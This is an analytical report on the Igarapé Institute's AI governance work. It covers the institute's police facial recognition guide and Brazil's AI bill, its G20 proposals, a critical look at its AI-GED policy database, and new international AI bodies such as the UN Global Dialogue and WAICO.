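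It does ask for accuracy figures for different population groups, which matter because critics have documented high error rates for women and Black people. Suppose a quarter of the festival crowd belongs to a group with a false-match rate of 0.3 per cent, and the rate for everyone else is about 0.033 per cent. The average is still 0.1 per cent, but about 75 of the 100 false alarms involve people in that group. Police also need to know what a supplier's rate measures. If 0.1 per cent applies to each comparison with a stored face, and the watchlist has 1,000 faces, about 63,000 people could trigger at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent.

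### Conditions or a ban

The institute acknowledged the global campaign for a moratorium or ban on police facial recognition but chose to set conditions for its use instead. The best argument for conditions is that police were already adopting these tools, and a force can start asking better questions about them before any legislature acts. The same questions also apply to crime prediction and social media monitoring, which a ban on facial recognition would not cover. A total ban would also rule out clearly valuable uses, such as finding a missing child, along with the harmful ones.

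Supporters of a ban can reply, with good reason, that even a perfectly accurate system would let the state follow anyone through a city, including people on their way to a protest, a clinic or a church. Human review would not prevent this. In Brazil, conditions on its use would also depend on institutions with little independent oversight, since the general data protection law largely exempts public security. Once a city has paid for a camera network, officials have a reason to find new uses for it.

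The institute conceded part of this argument. It wrote that some technologies, in their current state, could hardly meet its principles, so a police force that applied the guide strictly would sometimes have to refuse to buy them. The main difference is that a ban would require police to persuade lawmakers to permit a use, whereas the guide lets them decide for themselves whether it is justified. The ban's supporters have the better argument on this point for live facial recognition in public places, where a mistake can lead to an armed stop. For a map of burglaries, a prior assessment and an audit seem enough.

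### From the guide to Bill 2338/2023

On 13 May 2022 the institute emailed the guide to a commission of jurists that was drafting a single text to replace three earlier AI bills in the Senate. The commission's work became Bill 2338/2023, Brazil's general AI bill. The bill originally allowed continuous remote biometric identification in public places only if a specific federal law provided for it and a judge authorised it in an individual criminal case. The Senate later rewrote this as a ban with exceptions.

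| Issue | The 2022 guide | Bill passed by the Senate in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition in public | Allowed if police can meet the principles | Banned, with exceptions for criminal investigations, missing people, some crimes in progress and arrest warrants |
| Permission from a judge | May be necessary, for example to monitor individuals | Required in advance for criminal investigations |
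| Human control | A person must be able to reject the result | The responsible official must review the result |
| Predicting who will offend | Treated as more controversial than predicting places | Banned when based on personality, characteristics or past behaviour |

The bill is formally stricter than the guide, but its exception for arrest warrants is broad. The exception could cover the hypothetical festival search, with its 20 wanted people and 100 false alarms, if all 20 had warrants against them. The bill would require officials to review each match, which could prevent some wrongful arrests, but the cameras would still scan the other 99,980 people.

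The shared ideas do not prove that the guide influenced the bill. The institute drew its principles from 48 existing documents, and the jurists could have found human oversight and protection from discrimination in many of those documents. The email does show that the institute sent its work to the right people at the right time. The institute already had some standing on the subject, because the federal government's AI strategy had cited its studies of facial recognition and video surveillance.

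The Senate passed the bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, which also had to approve it before it could become law. While the bill was pending, police use of the technology continued. By 2025, according to Edler, several large Brazilian cities had built command centres with cameras that recognise faces and number plates in real time. São Paulo replaced Detecta with a new programme, Muralha Paulista, in 2024.

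## Who writes the rules for AI

Brazil's AI bill takes its risk-based approach from the European Union's AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by how much harm they could do and regulates the riskiest most strictly. Lawmakers in developing countries often borrow from Europe, a pattern the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect". Since 2023 the institute has argued that rules written in and for rich countries can fit poorer ones badly, and has tried to measure how few countries write them.

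### A task force, a primer and a brief

In 2023 the institute and New America brought together a Global Task Force on Predictive Analytics for Security and Development. Predictive analytics covers forecasts of crime, like CrimeRadar's, and of floods, disease outbreaks and traffic. Muggah (2023) explained in *AI governance first principles must include Global South* that the debate about AI rules was concentrated in North America and Western Europe, and that imported tools could do more harm than good in countries without rules of their own. The institute lists 15 task force members, including a data scientist at the University of Pretoria, a director at the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and the Nobel laureate who co-founded the news site Rappler.

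*Global Task Force on Predictive Analytics for Security and Sustainable Development* (Muggah, Seiler and LaForge, 2024) contains the background notes for the task force's three discussions. Muggah and his colleagues distinguish a system that does what its operator wants from one that also has acceptable effects on everyone else, a quality they call social alignment. For example, a crime forecast could save a police force money while sending every patrol to the same poor neighbourhood. The notes summarise other people's work and contain little new research, and a list of example uses is credited to ChatGPT.

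*Responsible and Safe AI* (Neaher, Laforge and colleagues, 2024), a primer for policymakers in the Global South, draws on these discussions. Its advice is mainly about procedure. A government should first decide which problem to solve, which stage of an AI system's life to target, and whether to seek a binding law or a recommendation. It should then put someone in charge, give an expert group a concrete task such as drafting a bill, and consult outsiders on the result. Once the policy is public, officials should monitor and adjust it as the technology changes.

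The primer also lists many possible measures, including audits of datasets, limits on facial recognition, labels for AI-generated content and "sandboxes" in which developers can experiment before release. The task force's most practical advice was for buyers. Buyers in poorer countries may know little about a supplier or the real costs of its product, so they need ways to share information and check claims. They also need data that represents their own populations, since a system trained on data from rich countries may work badly elsewhere.

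The menu gives no priorities or costs, which makes it less useful to a ministry with only a few staff. The roadmap specifically requires only the private sector to take part in consultations, although the task force wanted civil society to have a say in how developers design AI. In April 2024, Neaher and colleagues called the risk of AI systems acting outside their makers' intentions largely hypothetical. A year later, the institute was describing "safety and alignment" as the focus of its AI policy database.

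New America and the institute then took their argument to the G20, the group of large economies that Brazil chaired in 2024. T20 Brasil, the network of think tanks advising the G20 that year, published their brief. It proposed three steps:

- **A statement of goals.** The G20 would negotiate a declaration on AI governance that reflected the priorities of its Global South members. It need not be binding, and it could urge governments to adapt international practice to local conditions.
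- **A meeting of ministers.** Ministers responsible for the digital economy would discuss shared policy frameworks and ways to train officials, much as finance ministers met after the 2008 crisis.
- **An Equitable AI Development Forum.** Countries would invest together in datasets and computing power, link their researchers and design sandboxes. With help from foundations, they might pool AI resources as Gavi, the vaccine alliance, does for vaccines.

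The brief rejected a single global AI agency or treaty as insufficient and politically impossible.

The G20 did part of this, although the proposed forum does not appear to exist. AI governance with a focus on development was one of Brazil's four digital priorities, and South Africa's presidency was to continue the work, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #71 Advancing Rights-Respecting AI Governance and Digital Inclusion*. Gimpel notes in *Democratizing AI systems as DPGs* that the digital ministers also issued a declaration, which emphasised the role of open-source software in AI development. New America's brief, *Bridging the AI Governance Divide*, probably did not shape Brazil's priorities, because it appeared in late August 2024, when Brazil had already held the presidency for almost nine months.

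### How the institute built AI-GED

The brief relied on the institute's own count of AI policies. In January 2024, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Efforts in the Global South* presented 473 policies and recommendations dating from 2011 to 2023. The institute later expanded this collection into the AI Governance Ecosystem Database (AI-GED). By June 2025, the database held 734 AI policy instruments from 78 countries and regional organisations. The institute uses "policy instruments" to mean formal documents meant to guide or regulate AI, whether binding or not.

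Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* (2025) drew about half its entries from the OECD's online collection of national AI policies. The researchers merged the parts of each OECD policy into one entry and kept only policies introduced after 2017 with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the title. They then added documents from inventories of ethics guidelines, law firms' trackers and their own searches of Google, podcasts and YouTube.

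Each entry has codes for its type, the kind of body that issued it and the principles it supports. There are seven types, five kinds of issuer and five principles, and an entry can support several principles.

The title filter removes general technology policies that barely mention AI. It can also remove rules that govern AI under another name. China, for example, introduced rules for recommendation algorithms in this period. A binding rule whose title mentions "algorithms" but not AI would fail the filter and enter the database only if another source included it.

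### What the database contains

Government bodies issued 496 of the 734 instruments, or 68 per cent. Few of the documents are binding.

| Type of instrument | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Government programme | 283 | 39% |
| Recommendation | 224 | 31% |
| National strategy | 108 | 15% |
| Voluntary commitment | 81 | 11% |
| Report | 14 | 2% |
| Law | 12 | 2% |
| Binding agreement | 12 | 2% |

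The Igarapé Institute puts the share of binding instruments at 4 per cent, which it gets by adding two rounded figures. The exact share is 3.3 per cent, or 24 instruments, most of which were still proposals in January 2025. Only three comprehensive AI laws were active: the EU AI Act, China's interim measures on generative AI, and a Peruvian law that promotes AI for economic and social development.

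The United States had 131 entries, Britain 50 and Brazil five. Europe, Central Asia and North America together supplied 61 per cent of the total. But the Global South's share of new instruments rose from 20 per cent in 2017 to 38 per cent in 2024, which the institute called a modest but important step towards more inclusive governance.

### Testing the numbers

Comparing the two versions of the database shows how much its trends depend on coverage.

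| Year of instrument | January 2024 version | June 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 121 | 130 |
| 2020 | 77 | 79 |
| 2021 | 52 | 60 |
| 2022 | 24 | 101 |
| 2023 | 15 | 98 |
| 2024 | – | 77 |

In the first version of the dataset, AI policymaking seemed to collapse after 2019. The Igarapé Institute suggested that either most countries able or willing to regulate had already done so, or the dataset was missing policies. The newer count strongly supports the second explanation. The 2024 figure may also rise, and the institute warns that the apparent drop that year may come from outdated sources.

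The Global South's rising share also depends on coverage and is based on small numbers, roughly ten of 51 instruments in 2017 and 29 of 77 in 2024. The database's sources changed over the same period. One inventory, from the research group AlgorithmWatch, contributed to 22 per cent of Global North entries but 6 per cent of Global South entries. According to the institute's notes on its methods, AlgorithmWatch last updated it in April 2020. When an inventory weighted towards rich countries stops adding documents, other countries' share can rise even if governments behave as before. Some of the increase is probably real, since Sub-Saharan Africa went from three instruments in 2015–2019 to 12 in 2020–2024, but the size of that real increase cannot be determined from the database.

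China, India and Singapore account for 76 of the 183 Global South entries, or 42 per cent. The institute also treats China inconsistently. It counts China's policies towards the Global South, but leaves China out of the developing countries when it says that they produced only two of 109 notable AI models. China produced 15. The institute calls Peru the only developing country with a binding AI law, although the same list includes China's measures. By the institute's definition, two of the three active laws came from the Global South.

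The table of entries by income appears to have two rows swapped. It lists 105 entries for low-income countries and three for upper-middle-income countries. Yet most low-income countries are in Sub-Saharan Africa, which has only 15 entries in all, while China, Mexico and Brazil, all upper-middle-income countries, have 38 between them. Switching the rows would fix this, and the three low-income entries would then match the three from Rwanda.

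The institute describes AI-GED as a database of instruments "intended to improve safety and alignment". Only 391 of the 734 entries, or 53 per cent, have the code for safety, security and robustness, a category that also covers data privacy. The code for supporting AI innovation applies to 364 entries, some of which have both codes. AI-GED has no separate code for alignment. It is better understood as a general collection of AI policy documents, and its total is a poor measure of how much governments have done to make AI safe.

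The institute also found that countries better prepared for AI tend to have more instruments. Its preferred measure of preparedness is an International Monetary Fund index that combines digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and legal frameworks. Because the index includes laws, part of the correlation is automatic. The institute gives two figures, 46 and 53 per cent, for the share of instruments that come from the 15 best-prepared countries.

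Binding rules are scarce and documents are concentrated in rich countries, and neither finding depends on exact counts. Latin America and the Caribbean had about 5 per cent of entries in the first version and 6 per cent in the second, although the total grew by more than half. Missing documents may exaggerate the region's gap with rich countries, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

A count of documents cannot measure their quality, enforcement or influence. The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI and has influenced Brazil's bill, yet it counts as one entry, the same as a company's list of ethical principles. This is a serious limitation for the institute's argument about who has power over the rules.

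The Igarapé Institute acknowledges several of these problems. It says that the database needs constant updating and that some governments publish less than others, which can leave gaps and bias the results. It notes that the OECD collection excludes companies and civil society groups. That exclusion weakens the institute's finding that governments issued 92 per cent of Global South instruments but 63 per cent of Global North ones, because the Global South entries rely more heavily on the OECD.

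### Do rules made elsewhere deepen inequality?

The institute worries that countries left out of rule-making will also lose economically. Rich countries write rules mainly to prevent misuse, such as disinformation, privacy violations and weapons. According to the brief published by T20 Brasil, misuse may be less of a risk for poorer countries than "missed use", meaning that their clinics, schools and farms never get the benefits of AI. Rules built around control also favour large companies that can afford to comply, which makes it harder for local firms to compete. Foreign tools also arrive in places without suitable safeguards.

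Kenyan data labellers, who prepare the material used to train AI models, have suffered abusive working conditions and exposure to disturbing images. Most international AI principles contain little about such outsourced work. This supports the institute's argument, because people far from a harm can easily leave it out of the rules they write.

In the other case, Kenyan lawmakers proposed that companies obtain a costly licence before releasing an AI model. The idea was popular with US lawmakers and large American AI companies, but Kenyan start-ups objected that it would stifle them. Because Kenyans wrote this bill, more influence in international talks might not have prevented it. Local knowledge doesn't guarantee a good result either, as CrimeRadar's misleading first maps of Rio's favelas showed.

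Critics can also argue that computing power and skilled staff matter more than a role in writing rules. Many Latin American countries lack the expertise and resources to audit AI systems or enforce compliance, according to Brookings' *Smart AI regulation strategies for Latin American policymakers*. A government could copy an excellent law but have nobody able to check whether a bank's lending software complies with it. The institute partly accepts this, saying that laws alone cannot close the gap in readiness, and its G20 forum was largely a plan for sharing data and computing power. Rules still matter to countries that build little AI, because their police forces, banks and hospitals buy it from others.

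Early regulation might also drive investment away. In January 2024 the Igarapé Institute noted that officials feared restricting a technology that could soon change completely, or holding back their own companies. In 2025 it argued that unclear rules and weak policy frameworks also deter investors. It tested neither claim. Both could be true, because the effect depends on the rule. Requiring a licence for every new model would be expensive for a start-up, while requiring tests of systems sold to the police would not affect most companies.

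### New laws and institutions in 2025 and 2026

The institute's list of three active laws soon needed updating, because South Korea had already enacted an AI Basic Act due to take effect in 2026. South Korea counts as a developed country, so its law adds to the Global North's total. Latin American legislatures are considering several AI bills, but Brookings' *Regional cooperation crucial for AI safety and governance in Latin America* says the Global North has influenced these too. The first international treaty on AI, from the Council of Europe, had 37 signatories in November 2024, nearly all European.

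Developing countries had a larger presence at the UN. It held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia. Governments had promised the meeting in the 2024 Global Digital Compact, and a General Assembly resolution then established it, according to the United Nations (2026). A new international scientific panel on AI presented its annual report on the opening day, according to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

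Delegations from 163 countries attended the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. An earlier UN report, which the institute cites, found that 118 countries were not part of any international AI policy instrument. If both figures refer to the UN's 193 members, at least 88 of those 118 countries attended.

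The co-chairs' conclusions partly support the institute's critics. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that lasting gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. The co-chairs therefore called for investment and training, which is close to the institute's third proposal to the G20.

The meeting was for discussion and could not impose rules. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) called it a rare opportunity at a time when international cooperation is shrinking. Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics, see a risk of "hollowness" in new bodies such as the scientific panel. They also warn that competing systems led by the G7 and China could split technical standards. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

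China has created a separate body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). President Xi Jinping presented the organization as an answer to the call of the Global South. At the launch, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said, "Every nation needs a seat at the table," as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

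SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists Brazil, South Africa, Kenya and Indonesia among WAICO's first 37 members. WAICO plans to train people, support joint research and match countries' needs with suppliers. It resembles the forum that the institute wanted the G20 to create, but the institute wanted rich and poor countries to run that forum together. No G7 country is on the list, nor are India and Singapore, two of the three largest Global South contributors to AI-GED.

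SESEC, a European project on standards in China, notes that most members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization have limited technological capabilities. It leaves open whether they will have a real say or simply adopt Chinese-led standards. China's legislature ratified the agreement establishing the organisation on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, the foreign ministry said China was the first country to ratify it and was still working to make the organisation operational, according to Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). By then the organisation had 38 founding members.
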